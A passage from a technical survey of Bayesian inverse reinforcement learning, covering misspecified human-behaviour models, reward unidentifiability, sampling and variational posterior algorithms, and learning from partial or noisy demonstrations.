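The 2022 theorems require exact agreement about optimal policies or rankings, so they do not distinguish a tiny error from a disastrous one. A second paper by Skalse and Abate, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), measures the size of the error instead. An ordinary distance between reward functions would be a poor measure. The door values (1, 0, 0) and (10, 0, 0) are 9 apart but give the same ranking of the doors, whereas (0.01, 0, 0) and (0, 0.01, 0) are only 0.014 apart but give different best doors.

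Their measure removes the differences that do not affect the ranking of policies, then compares what is left on a scale from 0 to 1. In the three-door room, this means subtracting each set's average from its values, scaling the result to length one, and halving the distance between the two results. The distance from H1 is 0 for (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), 0.5 for H2 and 0.87 for H3. Skalse and Abate conclude from their analysis that very mild errors in the model of behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

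Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although their first theorem is just as alarming. They measure the error in the model by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they construct a partner whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the learner's model in every state and under every reward, yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half of its largest possible value.

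The construction changes the partner's behaviour only at the recorded actions. In the example, actions are numbers between 0 and 1, and the learner has seen just one. Under certain rewards, the partner is a billion times more likely to choose an action in a tiny interval around it than the model implies. The interval contains all the data but is so small that the overall divergence hardly changes. Real partners are unlikely to have biases that coincide with the recorded actions.

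Hong and colleagues' second theorem excludes such cases by assuming strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that once an action starts to become less likely as a reward increases, it cannot become more likely again. Under this assumption, the expected squared error in the reward is at most 2/c times the average divergence between the true behaviour and the model, where c measures how strongly the assumption holds. They admit that even a simple navigation problem can violate the assumption.

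They also bound the divergence caused by particular biases. When the partner's discount factor differs from the assumed one, their bound is proportional to the difference, but the constant can be huge. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8, the bound is 50. This gives no useful guarantee, because a model that gave all five actions equal probability could never have a divergence above ln 5, about 1.6.

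Their experiments are more informative. In three small gridworlds with lava, the learner had to infer a goal's reward from a simulated partner who either was short-sighted or underestimated how often moves went astray. In the game Lunar Lander, it had to infer where the landing pad was. The error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the divergence, so small divergences did not produce large errors.

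For a test with real behaviour, Hong and colleagues collected landings from ten people, who often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a policy to imitate these people and used it as the true partner. The learner's model of the partner began as a near-optimal policy and moved step by step towards the human one, and the learner's estimate of the pad's position improved along the way. Some improvement was inevitable, because the last model was the true partner's own policy. The useful finding is that at no step did a small remaining error in the model cause a large error in the reward.

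Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues use the ordinary distance between rewards, assume that exactly one reward function fits the data best, and leave open whether log-concavity is common. Hong and colleagues' experiments also had only one unknown number each, so there were few wrong answers the data could support. The two sets of results are compatible, because Skalse and Abate study what could happen across all reward functions, while Hong and colleagues test a few plausible biases in simple tasks. The experiments are good evidence that moderate errors can be harmless when the learner already knows most of the reward function, but much weaker evidence that they can be harmless when hundreds of rewards are unknown.

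### Mistakes that help the learner

A partner's errors can also make its behaviour more informative. An optimal partner always takes A over B, whether they are worth 1 and 0 or 1 and 0.5. A Boltzmann partner with β = 2 takes A 88 per cent of the time in the first case and 73 per cent in the second, so the frequency of its mistakes shows how strongly it prefers A.

Chan and colleagues tested how far this extends to other kinds of error. They used simulated partners because nobody knows a real person's true reward function, so they couldn't have checked the learner's answer. Each partner had one of eight biases. Some exaggerated the chance of good outcomes or their control over chance events, some planned only a few steps ahead, and some gave losses more weight than gains. The environments were 20 randomly generated decision processes with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions.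 The learner calculated the exact posterior from up to 30 steps of behaviour, and its score was based on the posterior probability of the true reward function.

When the learner knew the partner's bias, seven of the eight biases had at least one setting at which it learned more than from a fully rational partner. The exception was the bias about gains and losses. Many settings, however, made inference harder. At 30 steps, the learner did best with a moderately optimistic partner, a partner who underestimated its control over events, and a Boltzmann partner with β = 10.

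In a driving simulation that illustrates the mechanism, a driver had to merge into traffic, and the learner considered four possible reward functions that differed in how much the driver valued speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars under all four reward functions. Drivers who planned three or five steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they valued speed enough.

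| Driver's planning horizon | Average information gained | Typical probability of the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.696 | 0.50 |
| 5 steps | 0.562 | 0.44 |
| 7 steps | 0.004 | 0.25 |

The last column shows Chan and colleagues' scores converted into probabilities by taking a geometric mean. The learner began with a probability of 0.25 for each reward function, so it learned almost nothing from the most far-sighted driver.

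These gains depend on a correct model of the bias. When the learner assumed a Boltzmann partner with β = 10 but the partner had one of the other biases, the results were much worse, and in some cases the learner would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its prior. In one gridworld, a short-sighted partner walked to a nearby reward because a larger one was beyond its planning horizon. The Boltzmann learner took this as evidence that the distant reward was not much larger.

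However, an approximate model of the bias was often enough. A learner that assumed the right kind of bias at the wrong strength usually did much better than one that assumed the Boltzmann model. The same was true of a learner that confused two forms of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a fixed planning horizon. This supports the view that better models of people are worth building even if they are imperfect, although all the partners were simulated and each had only one bias.

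### Inferring the mistakes as well

The simplest remedy is to treat β as unknown and infer it with the reward, as Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis did. This protects the learner against overconfidence when the partner is noisier than expected. It would slow but not prevent the robot's mistake about the person who habitually walks through B. If we give each hypothesis its best-fitting β, which is 0 for H1 and about 0.85 for H3, then H3 explains ten walks only 2.3 times as well as H1, but a hundred walks about 3,700 times as well.

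Inferring β also does not determine the scale of the reward unless the learner knows the size of at least one gap in value between options. If the robot knows that two doors differ in value by exactly 1, and the person takes the better one 73 per cent of the time, it can infer that β is 1. It can then measure the other gaps, which would have prevented the earlier mistake about the effort worth 0.7. This calibration assumes that the person is equally careful in both situations.

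A more ambitious approach is to infer the whole pattern of mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann show why this cannot work without further assumptions. They use the term "planner" for the rule that turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including all the person's biases. If the planner can be anything, every reward function fits every behaviour. A person who always chooses A may value A and plan well, care about nothing and choose A regardless, or dislike A and always do what is worst for them.

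Watching the person in more environments may not help, because each of these explanations can also fit the new behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann also use an earlier result on corrupted rewards to show that a learner with no assumptions about the planner cannot protect itself by acting cautiously. Whatever policy it chooses, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the largest possible regret.

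Preferring simple explanations is not enough to identify a person's reward function from their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both. They prove that, in any reasonable programming language, three useless explanations are close to the simplest possible. In the first, the person has a constant reward and a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward. In the second, the person is rewarded for doing whatever they do and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The third reverses the signs of both the reward and the planner in the second. Reversing both signs in the correct explanation also leaves its length almost unchanged, so comparing lengths cannot distinguish a person's values from their opposite.

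They conjecture that the correct explanation is longer than the useless ones, and support this with evidence that human biases are complicated. They note, for instance, that people disagree with one another, and sometimes with their own earlier judgements, about which choices are rational. But what they prove is enough to show that a preference for simplicity will not single out the correct explanation.

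Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people are likely to want or about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which observation alone cannot supply. The Boltzmann model already includes one such assumption, that β is zero or positive. Only this assumption rules out the door values (−1, 0, 0) with β = −2, which give the same 0.881 probability of choosing A over B as the values (1, 0, 0) with β = 2. Few people would object to it, but the learner could not have obtained it from the walks.

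Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to keep such assumptions weak and learn the rest of the planner with a neural network. In an early version of the work, as Armstrong and Mindermann describe it, one approach assumed that the partner was close to noisily rational, and another learned the planner from examples with known rewards. Chan and colleagues report that the method improved very little on assuming a Boltzmann partner, which Shah and colleagues attributed to their network being brittle compared with exact planning. Hong and colleagues summarise Shah and colleagues' conclusion as that learning biases without prior knowledge is difficult.

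Kim and colleagues' bound on the partner's lost value does not solve the problem either. The person who walks through B seven times in ten loses 0.7 per walk under H1 and H2 and 0.3 under H3. A bound of 0.5 would keep only H3, which is false, and a bound of 0.8 would keep all three hypotheses.

Examples with known rewards give the most direct information about a person's mistakes. The robot could ask the person to walk to a door other than B when B is nearest, and count how often they walk through B instead. If they often did, it could add the habit to its model and give less weight to their other walks through B. The robot would still have to assume that the person wanted to follow the instruction, and that they are as inattentive during the test as they are without instructions.

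## Computing the posterior

The Boltzmann model gives a simple formula for the probability of a demonstration, but evaluating it for a given reward function requires that function's optimal action values Q*, which the learner finds by solving the partner's decision problem. This is easy with three candidate reward functions, but with infinitely many the learner has to approximate the posterior. The main algorithms differ in how they limit planning.

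### From behaviour to a posterior

Suppose the partner passes through states s₁, …, s_T and takes actions a₁, …, a_T in an environment that does not change. For a given reward function r and inverse temperature β, the probability of this demonstration is

P(s₁) × π²(a₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × π²(a₂ | s₂) × … × π²(a_T | s_T).

The π² factors come from the partner's choices and the others from the environment. If the learner knows the transition probabilities, the environment's factors are the same for every reward function. They appear both in the numerator of Bayes' rule and in the total by which the rule divides, so they cancel, as Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis prove. What remains is

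P(r, β | demonstration) ∝ P(r, β) × Π [exp(βQ*(s_t, a_t)) / Σ exp(βQ*(s_t, a′))],

where the product runs over the observed steps and the sum over the actions available at each step. If a person slips on a wet floor, the slip itself is therefore no evidence about what they want. The learner still needs the transition probabilities to calculate Q*, because what a step reveals about someone's aims depends on where it was likely to lead.

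In the three-door example, suppose the robot knows that the person's β is 2. It opens A and B, and the person walks through A.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of choosing A | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 1/3 | e²/(e² + 1) = 0.881 | 0.294 | 0.468 |
| H2 | 1/3 | e²/(e² + 1) = 0.881 | 0.294 | 0.468 |
| H3 | 1/3 | 1/(e² + 1) = 0.119 | 0.040 | 0.063 |

The products add up to 0.627, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. After a second identical walk, the probabilities are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009. H1 and H2 stay tied however many times this walk is repeated, because they give it the same probability.

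### The denominator

All three hypotheses have the same denominator here, e² + 1, so a robot that left it out would get the same posterior. In general, the denominator depends on both the reward function and β, and leaving it out changes the posterior.

Suppose the robot also considers a fourth hypothesis, under which A and B are both worth 1. An indifferent person walks through A only half the time, so ten walks in a row through A are about 290 times as probable under H1 as under the fourth hypothesis. The numerator for each walk is e² under both hypotheses, so without the denominator the robot would consider indifference an equally good explanation of the walks.

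Dropping the denominator also favours reward functions with higher rewards. Adding 1 to the value of every door leaves the person's behaviour unchanged but multiplies each numerator by e². After ten walks, the higher values would seem about 500 million times as probable. In a process that goes on forever, adding a constant to the reward of every state has the same effect. Raising a reward never lowers any Q*, so the product of the numerators is largest when every state has the highest reward the prior allows. Under a uniform prior, this constant reward function would then be the most probable, whatever the partner did.

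Inference about β fails in a similar way. If the person walks through A nine times and B once, the product of the numerators under H1 is e^(9β), which grows without limit as β increases. The learner would therefore conclude that the person never makes mistakes, even though one of the ten choices was a mistake. The full expression, e^(9β)/(e^β + 1)¹⁰, is largest at β = ln 9, where the person takes the better door nine times in ten.

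Ramachandran and Amir include a factor 1/Z in their 2007 likelihood and describe Z as "the appropriate normalizing constant". But in the proof that their algorithm converges quickly, they ignore Z and use β times the sum of the Q* values as the logarithm of the posterior. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis read the whole 2007 model as lacking this denominator, and call this "ad hoc" choice probably its weakest point. Later papers, including Choi and Kim's in 2011, write out the sum in the denominator in full.

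### Sampling reward functions

The learner cannot list every reward function in a larger problem. With 100 states and ten possible rewards for each, there are 10¹⁰⁰ reward functions. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods instead move from one reward function to another, spending time in each region of the space in proportion to its posterior probability. Averages over the visited reward functions then approximate averages over the posterior.

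Metropolis–Hastings is the basic method of this kind. The algorithm proposes a new reward function, r′, based on the current one, r, for example by adding a small random amount to each reward. It calculates prior times likelihood for both and divides the result for r′ by the result for r. If the ratio is at least 1, it moves to r′. Otherwise, it moves with a probability equal to the ratio, and if it doesn't move, it records r again. This rule assumes that proposing r′ from r is as likely as the reverse, and it needs a correction when that isn't true. Bayes' rule divides by the same total for every reward function, so the total cancels in the ratio and the algorithm doesn't have to calculate it.

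After the first walk in the three-door example, the ratio for a move from H1 to H2 is 1, so the algorithm always accepts that move. It accepts a move from H1 to H3 with probability 0.119/0.881 = 0.135, and always accepts the move back. In the long run, it spends about 47 per cent of its time at each of H1 and H2 and 6 per cent at H3.

The algorithm rejects most large steps because they land on improbable reward functions, while small steps produce long runs of nearly identical samples. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis draw each proposed reward function and β from the prior instead of stepping from the current one. The prior and proposal then cancel in the acceptance probability, leaving only the ratio of the likelihoods, but few draws from the prior will make a long demonstration likely.

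Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, moves between neighbouring points on a grid of reward functions and reuses its previous planning:

1. Pick a random starting point r and find its optimal policy π.
2. Pick one of r's neighbours, r′, at random.
3. Calculate the value of every action under r′, assuming that the partner follows π afterwards.
4. If some action is better than the one π takes, π is no longer optimal. Find the new optimal policy by improving π until no better action remains.
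5. Accept or reject r′ by the Metropolis–Hastings rule, then return to step 2.

Neighbouring reward functions usually have similar optimal policies, so step 4 takes little work. But step 3 requires solving a set of linear equations, with one unknown per state, for every proposal, including those the algorithm rejects.

Ramachandran and Amir prove that, with a uniform prior, the number of steps PolicyWalk needs grows only with the square of the number of states N. The proof omits the denominator and also assumes that the largest possible reward shrinks in proportion to 1/N. They consider this assumption harmless because the learner can scale the rewards up afterwards. But with such small rewards and a fixed β, the modelled partner behaves almost at random in a large environment. To keep the partner equally reliable, β would have to grow in proportion to N, and the bound on the number of steps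 would then grow exponentially. The theorem therefore gives little assurance that PolicyWalk is fast when the demonstrations come from a competent partner.

Katupilla and Lakshminath run 100 rounds of Bellman updates for each likelihood they evaluate. On their grid of 100 states, 500 passes over 20 short demonstrations took 134 seconds. Spreading 100 passes over eight processors cut the time from 41.2 to 8.6 seconds, but the demonstrations were sorted by partner much less accurately, and the same happened with 16 processors. When a problem is so large that planning requires a neural network, a single solution can take hours, and a sampler would need thousands of them, as Chan and van der Schaar (2021) point out in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

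### Sampling values instead

Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this planning by reversing the calculation. Going from rewards to Q* means looking arbitrarily far ahead, but going from Q* to rewards takes a single step:

r(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q*(s′, a′).

In the hall with the bench and the kitchen, with γ = 0.9, walking right has a value of 0.81 and the best action in the corridor has a value of 0.9. The reward for walking right in the hall must therefore be 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0. The learner does not need to know how the corridor action got its value.

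Their algorithm, ValueWalk, proposes a complete set of Q-values. It calculates the likelihood directly from them, derives the rewards with the equation above and calculates their prior probability. It multiplies the likelihood and prior by a determinant, because equal volumes in the space of Q-values can correspond to unequal volumes in the space of rewards. In practice, omitting the determinant made no significant difference to the samples. The algorithm then accepts or rejects the Q-values and their rewards together.

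Because every part of this calculation is simple, the learner can also compute the slope of the posterior. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo uses this slope to propose distant points that are still probable, so it rejects fewer proposals and produces fewer near-duplicate samples.

Bajgar and colleagues compared ValueWalk with the original PolicyWalk and with a version of it that also uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, on square grids of three sizes. They measured the time per effective sample, which corrects for the similarity between successive samples.

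| States | PolicyWalk | PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | ValueWalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.86 s | 0.80 s | 0.20 s |
| 36 | 9.00 s | 4.18 s | 0.71 s |
| 144 | 246.43 s | 18.44 s | 0.77 s |

At 144 states, a thousand effective samples would take about 68 hours with PolicyWalk and 13 minutes with ValueWalk. The better proposals make sampling 13 times faster, and the reversed calculation makes it a further 24 times faster. The two methods' distributions did not differ significantly on the smallest grid, so there was no sign that the extra speed reduced accuracy.

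The posterior on that grid also shows why a single best guess can mislead. The true reward of the goal was 10, but the demonstrations were also consistent with a slightly negative one. Reaching the goal ended the episode, so the partner could have been heading there to escape worse squares. The samples captured this dependence between rewards, since the goal's reward was negative only when the rewards of other squares were negative too.

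ValueWalk can also handle continuous states if a neural network represents the Q-values. Bajgar and colleagues tested this version on three standard control simulations: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a double pendulum and landing a spacecraft. It needed fewer demonstrations than AVRIL, the variational method described next, to come close to the partner's performance, but it took 2 to 19 hours, compared with 1 to 5 minutes for AVRIL.

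### Variational inference

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. The designer chooses a convenient family of distributions q(r), such as Gaussians, and the learner looks for the member closest to the posterior as measured by the KL divergence. It cannot calculate this divergence directly, but for any q,

log P(demonstration) = E_q[log P(demonstration | r)] − KL(q ‖ prior) + KL(q ‖ posterior).

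The left-hand side does not depend on q, so maximizing the sum of the first two terms on the right minimizes the last one. The first term favours reward functions that explain the behaviour, and the second keeps q close to the prior.

The first term again requires Q* for many different reward functions. Chan and van der Schaar avoid this in their algorithm, Approximate Variational Reward Imitation Learning (AVRIL), by training two neural networks side by side. One gives a mean and a variance for the reward in each state, and the other gives a single set of Q-values. They maximise

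log-likelihood under the Q-values − KL(q ‖ prior) + λ × log q(Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′)),

with each term added up over the demonstrations. The expression in the last bracket is the reward that the Q-values imply for an observed step from s to s′. *X-KD* (2026), a paper on training language models to imitate others, points out that the likelihood in this objective no longer depends on the reward. Only the last term connects the two, and λ sets how strongly.

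Chan and van der Schaar designed AVRIL for settings such as hospitals, where the learner has only records of past decisions and cannot try out a policy on patients. They report that it performed about as well as specialised imitation methods on medical data and control simulations.

But a single set of Q-values cannot represent uncertainty about those values. After many walks through A, door C is worth either 0 or 1 with equal probability under the true posterior. AVRIL's second network has to give C one value, and the last term pulls the reward distribution towards that value. The distribution's width then depends heavily on λ. In a nine-state grid, Bajgar and colleagues found in 2026 that with λ = 0.2 the standard deviation of the reward was below 0.2 in five states where it should have been between 40 and 64. With λ = 0.5 it was below 0.001 in eight states. With λ = 0.1 the distribution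 was essentially the prior. They add that Chan and van der Schaar give no guidance on choosing λ.

### Variational inference over values

Bajgar and colleagues' 2026 method, Q-based variational inverse reinforcement learning (QVIRL), combines ValueWalk's reversal with variational inference. For each action in each state, a neural network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for the Q-value, and a list of numbers used to calculate its correlations with other Q-values. The correlations matter because adding the same amount to every Q-value in a state leaves the partner's behaviour there unchanged, so the learner can be very unsure of each value but quite sure of the differences between them.

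QVIRL needs three main approximations. To derive rewards from Q-values, the learner needs the value of the best action in the next state, but the maximum of several Gaussian quantities is not Gaussian. QVIRL takes the maximum of two at a time and replaces it with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance, a method that Clark published in 1961. If two actions have independent values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the larger value has a mean of 0.56 and a standard deviation of 0.83. A simpler option is to use the value of the action with the highest mean. In this example it would give a mean of 0, which underestimates the value of the next state and so overestimates the reward in the current one.

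The likelihood is also hard to calculate, because the learner has to average the Boltzmann formula over uncertain Q-values. QVIRL's approximation shrinks the gap between two actions' mean Q-values, and shrinks it more when the gap is more uncertain. With β = 2, a mean gap of 1 and independent standard deviations of 1, the approximation gives the action with the higher mean a probability of 0.75, while numerical integration gives 0.73. Without uncertainty, the probability would be 0.881.

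QVIRL assumes that the posterior is Gaussian. On the nine-state grid, several of the true reward distributions were noticeably skewed, although the approximation roughly matched their means and variances.

The main test used 100 random grids of 64 squares. In each grid, the learner received the true value of β, which was 2, and five demonstrations of at most five steps. Bajgar and colleagues treated 5,000 samples from ValueWalk as the true posterior. They gave AVRIL the transition probabilities and tuned its λ on ten separate grids to match the ValueWalk posterior as closely as possible.

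| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards within the 90% interval | 89% | 90% | 52% |
| Average distance from ValueWalk's reward posterior | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |
| Difference from ValueWalk's predicted action probabilities | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Return of the policy for the mean reward | 75.4 | 70.8 | −22.2 |

The returns use a scale on which a random policy scores 0 and the optimal policy scores 100. QVIRL's intervals contained the true reward about as often as they should, while AVRIL's were much too narrow. The two methods differed far less in predicting what the partner would do, where QVIRL was only slightly closer than AVRIL to ValueWalk. All these comparisons come from the developers of QVIRL and ValueWalk, and the simulated partners followed the behaviour model the learner assumed.

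QVIRL also works in environments that are too large for ValueWalk. In simulations of lunar landing and motorway driving, it came close to the partner's performance with fewer demonstrations than competing methods. From 20 demonstrations given as raw screen images, it scored 19.7 in the video game Pong and 701 in Space Invaders. IQ-Learn, a non-Bayesian method that learns one set of Q-values, scored 20.0 and 740. But QVIRL was better at predicting actions that the learner had not seen, with an average log-likelihood of −2.1 against IQ-Learn's −12.4 in Pong and −5.2 against −9.0 in Space Invaders.

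Bajgar and colleagues also tested QVIRL with the wrong β in small grids. Slightly underestimating the partner's reliability generally did less harm than overestimating it. With few demonstrations, assuming a noisier partner than the real one gave the best results.

### When the average reward is enough

A learner that has stopped watching and now wants to act needs surprisingly little of the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir prove that if it wants the highest expected return, it can average the reward functions and plan as though the average were the true one. For a fixed policy π, the value of a state is a weighted sum of rewards:

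V(s) = w₁r(s₁) + w₂r(s₂) + … + w_N r(s_N).

The weights are the expected discounted numbers of visits π makes to each state. They depend on the policy and the environment but not on the reward function. The expected value of π over the posterior is therefore the same weighted sum with each reward replaced by its posterior mean, so the policy that is best for the mean reward is also best in expectation. The argument fails once the learner shares the environment with a partner who responds to the learner, because the partner's behaviour then depends on the reward, and so do the weights.

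After the first walk, the posterior mean values of doors A, B and C are 0.937, 0.063 and 0.468. A robot that has to walk through one door itself should choose A. No hypothesis gives door C a value of 0.468, but that doesn't matter for expected return.

Choi and Kim object that the posterior mean averages over many reward functions that contradict the demonstration. In their example, five states form a chain with true rewards of 0.1, 0, 0, 0 and 1. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other returns to the first state. The uncertain move is optimal in every state, and the partner demonstrates it. The learner knows the three middle rewards and infers the other two. The optimal action under the posterior mean is nevertheless to return when in the first state and, with a uniform prior, in the second state too. The most probable reward function gives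 the right policy in both cases.

The example is consistent with Ramachandran and Amir's theorem. A noisy partner could have chosen the right-hand move by mistake, and a learner that allows for this can do better on average by departing from the demonstration. It does worse in the example because the partner made no mistakes. However, the most probable reward function represents a posterior with several peaks poorly, as Ramachandran and Amir note. In the three-door example, a learner using it would have to pick H1 or H2 arbitrarily.

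Choi and Kim also compared the most probable reward function with the posterior mean on larger grids. With the correct Gaussian prior, the most probable reward function lost less value in all four settings where they could run both. It lost 0.16 compared with 2.21 in one setting, and 0.77 compared with 0.90 in another. With a uniform prior, it did better in three settings and worse in one. An exact posterior mean would have the highest expected return if the model were correct, so its worse results probably reflect sampling error or the partner's behaviour, which was less noisy than the likelihood assumes.

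The spread of the posterior matters when a learner's objective depends on more than expected return. Suppose the robot must choose between door C and a side exit that is certainly worth 0.4. Door C has the higher expected value, 0.468, but is worthless with probability 0.53. A cautious robot might take the side exit, but it would need to know more than the average to make that choice sensibly.

The same is true of a learner meant to limit its largest loss in any state. Ramachandran and Amir extend their theorem to this case, but their argument only works if losses are added across states. Suppose the reward functions r₁ and r₂ are equally probable. In one state, the learner's action loses 1 under r₁ and nothing under r₂. In a second state, the learner can choose an action that loses 1 only under r₂ or another that loses 1.1 only under r₁. The first is better under the mean reward, with an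 expected loss of 0.5 instead of 0.55, but the largest loss across the two states is then always 1. With the second, the largest loss is 1.1 under r₁ and 0 under r₂, or 0.55 on average.

A common measure for risk-averse planning is the average return in the worst tenth of cases. On the 100 random grids, planning for this measure with ValueWalk's posterior raised it from 59.9 to 62.1, a gain smaller than the standard error of either figure. It also lowered the expected return from 112.1 to 107.7. (Averages over the posterior can exceed 100 because the scale refers to the true reward.) With QVIRL, the worst-tenth average barely changed, from 49.0 to 49.7, while the expected return fell from 106.4 to 89.6. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that QVIRL approximates the extremes of the posterior less well than its mean.

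## Partial information about the partner's behaviour

The algorithms in the previous section start from a list of the states the partner visited and the actions it took. The list may cover only a few of the states or contain gaps or errors, and the partner may not have known everything about the environment. Kleine Büning and colleagues use "partial information" for a list that covers only the states and actions that happened to occur. Other authors use similar terms for faulty recordings and for ill-informed partners, which require different changes to the method.

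### Trajectories and complete policies

With full information, the learner observes the partner's complete policy, which gives the probability of every action in every state. With partial information, it observes only a trajectory, meaning the states and actions that occurred in one episode. Kleine Büning and colleagues suggest that full information is realistic when episodes are long enough, or when the learner repeats the same policy so often that it effectively knows the partner's response.

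A complete Boltzmann policy reveals a great deal. Taking the logarithm of the odds between two actions gives

ln [π²(a | s) / π²(a′ | s)] = β × [Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, a′)],

so the learner can calculate β times every such difference exactly. If the robot knew that the person chooses A with probability 0.881 and B with probability 0.119, it would find that β times the gap between them is ln(0.881/0.119) = 2. It still couldn't separate β from the gap.

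A trajectory gives only one random draw from the policy at each step. To estimate the same quantity from repeated walks, the robot would have to count how often the person chooses each door. For large n, the standard error of its estimate after n walks is about 1/√(n × 0.881 × 0.119). The error is about 0.31 after 100 walks, and reducing it to 0.1 takes about 950 walks.

In the maze where Kleine Büning and colleagues tested partial information, a trajectory shows only a small part of the partner's policy. The maze has 392 states with four actions in each, so a complete policy contains 392 × 3 = 1,176 independent probabilities. An episode ends with probability 0.1 at every step, so it lasts about ten steps on average. Even if the partner never visited the same state twice, the learner would need about 40 episodes to see one choice in every state. It would need more in practice because the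 routes all start from the same square and overlap.

The Bayesian formula stays the same because its likelihood is a product over the observed steps, so unvisited states contribute no factors. The posterior is simply wider than it would be with more data.

Ng and Russell's inequalities require a complete policy. The matrix (I − γP_π)⁻¹ adds up rewards over the partner's whole future, so the learner has to know what the partner would do in every state it might reach. Suppose the recording ends just after a person steps from the hall into the corridor. To write the inequality for that step, the learner needs to know whether the person would have gone on to the kitchen. The learner could accept any reward function that satisfies the inequalities for at least one completion of the policy, but if the partner has visited ten of the 392 states in the maze, there are 4³⁸², or about 10²³⁰, possible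 completions.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments* (Choi and Kim, 2011) describes and extends another of Ng and Russell's methods, which uses trajectories. The method searches for a reward function under which the recorded trajectories have a higher average return than the other policies the algorithm has found so far. This avoids filling in the missing actions, but an average over a few short trajectories is a noisy estimate of the return of the partner's policy.

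Kleine Büning and colleagues used the inequalities with full information and an optimal partner, and used the Bayesian method with trajectories and a noisy partner. Because the information and the partner's optimality both changed, their results do not show how much performance the learner loses by seeing only trajectories.

### Unvisited states and random episode lengths

The learner can infer something about states the partner never visits, because Q* depends on everything an action could lead to. In the hall with the bench and the kitchen, suppose the learner knows that the bench is worth 0.5, that γ is 0.9 and that β is 5, and considers it equally likely that the kitchen is worth 0.5 or 1. It then sees the person go to the bench. This choice has a probability of 0.56 if the kitchen is worth 0.5 and 0.14 if it is worth 1, so the probability that the kitchen is worth 1 falls from 0.5 to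 0.20, although the learner has not seen anyone enter the kitchen or the corridor.

The partner's behaviour gives no direct evidence about a state that the partner could not have reached, such as door C while it is closed. The learner's estimate for C then depends on how the prior relates C to the other doors. If the prior treats the doors as independent, the estimate for C doesn't change. If the doors share features, evidence about A can also change the estimate for C. On the simplex, where the values must sum to one, repeatedly seeing the partner walk through A lowers the estimate for C, even though the partner could not have chosen C.

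The random length of the episodes does not affect the posterior in the maze. It multiplies the probability of a T-step trajectory by 0.9^(T−1) × 0.1, and this factor cancels because it is the same for every reward function and every β. Kleine Büning and colleagues write their formula for a fixed length only to keep the notation short.

The factor would not cancel if the length depended on the reward in ways that the recorded states and actions do not capture. For example, if the partner decides when to stop, stopping is an action and needs its own factor in the likelihood. Deleting recordings of failed attempts causes a similar problem, because what counts as a failure depends on what the partner wanted.

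### Gaps and errors in the record

In *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise*, Suresh and Doshi (2021) had a robot learn to sort onions by watching a human worker at a conveyor belt. People walking past sometimes blocked the camera, and the software that interpreted the images had an estimated error rate of 30 per cent. The learner knew which frames were blocked and roughly how often the software was wrong.

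In this situation, the likelihood is a sum over everything that could have happened:

P(observations | r) = Σ P(trajectory | r) × Π O(o_t | s_t, a_t).

The sum runs over complete trajectories, and O(o | s, a) is the probability that the learner records o when the partner takes action a in state s. A blocked frame contributes no O factor.

How much a gap in the observations matters depends on what the learner sees before and after it. If the learner sees a person in the hall, loses sight of them for one step and then sees them in the kitchen, the person must have gone through the corridor, so no information is lost. If the camera fails while the person chooses between doors A and B, and they do not reappear, the learner has to add the probabilities of the two doors. The total is 1 under every hypothesis, so the walk provides no evidence about which hypothesis is true.

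The transition probabilities no longer cancel, because they differ between the terms of the sum. Suppose a person who tries to go right slips to the left one time in ten. If the learner sees them arrive at the bench on the left but did not see the step, it must allow that they may have been heading for the kitchen on the right.

Recording errors weaken the evidence without removing it. Suppose the robot's camera confuses A and B 30 per cent of the time, and β is 2. Under H1, the robot records A with probability 0.7 × 0.881 + 0.3 × 0.119 = 0.652, and under H3 with probability 0.348. Each recorded A multiplies the odds of H1 against H3 by 1.9 instead of 7.4, so it takes about three of them to match one error-free observation. A robot that treated every recording as correct would mistake the camera's errors for the person's. If it considered all possible door values, it would infer that the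 values of A and B differ by about 0.31 instead of 1.

The main difficulty is the number of terms in the sum. The onion task has 144 states and five actions, so each blocked frame could hold any of 720 state-action pairs. Recordings have four blocked frames on average, which could in principle be filled in 720⁴ ways, or about 270 billion.

Bogert and Doshi's first method, from 2014, avoided the sum by dropping the missing steps. It is a maximum-entropy method, so it relies on averages of the observed behaviour. If part of a route is out of sight, these averages make the partner seem to avoid the places the learner cannot see. As *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains, Bogert and Doshi therefore calculated the averages for candidate policies over the visible states only. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes their test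 problem, in which a robot had to infer patrolling robots' reward functions to plan a route around them.

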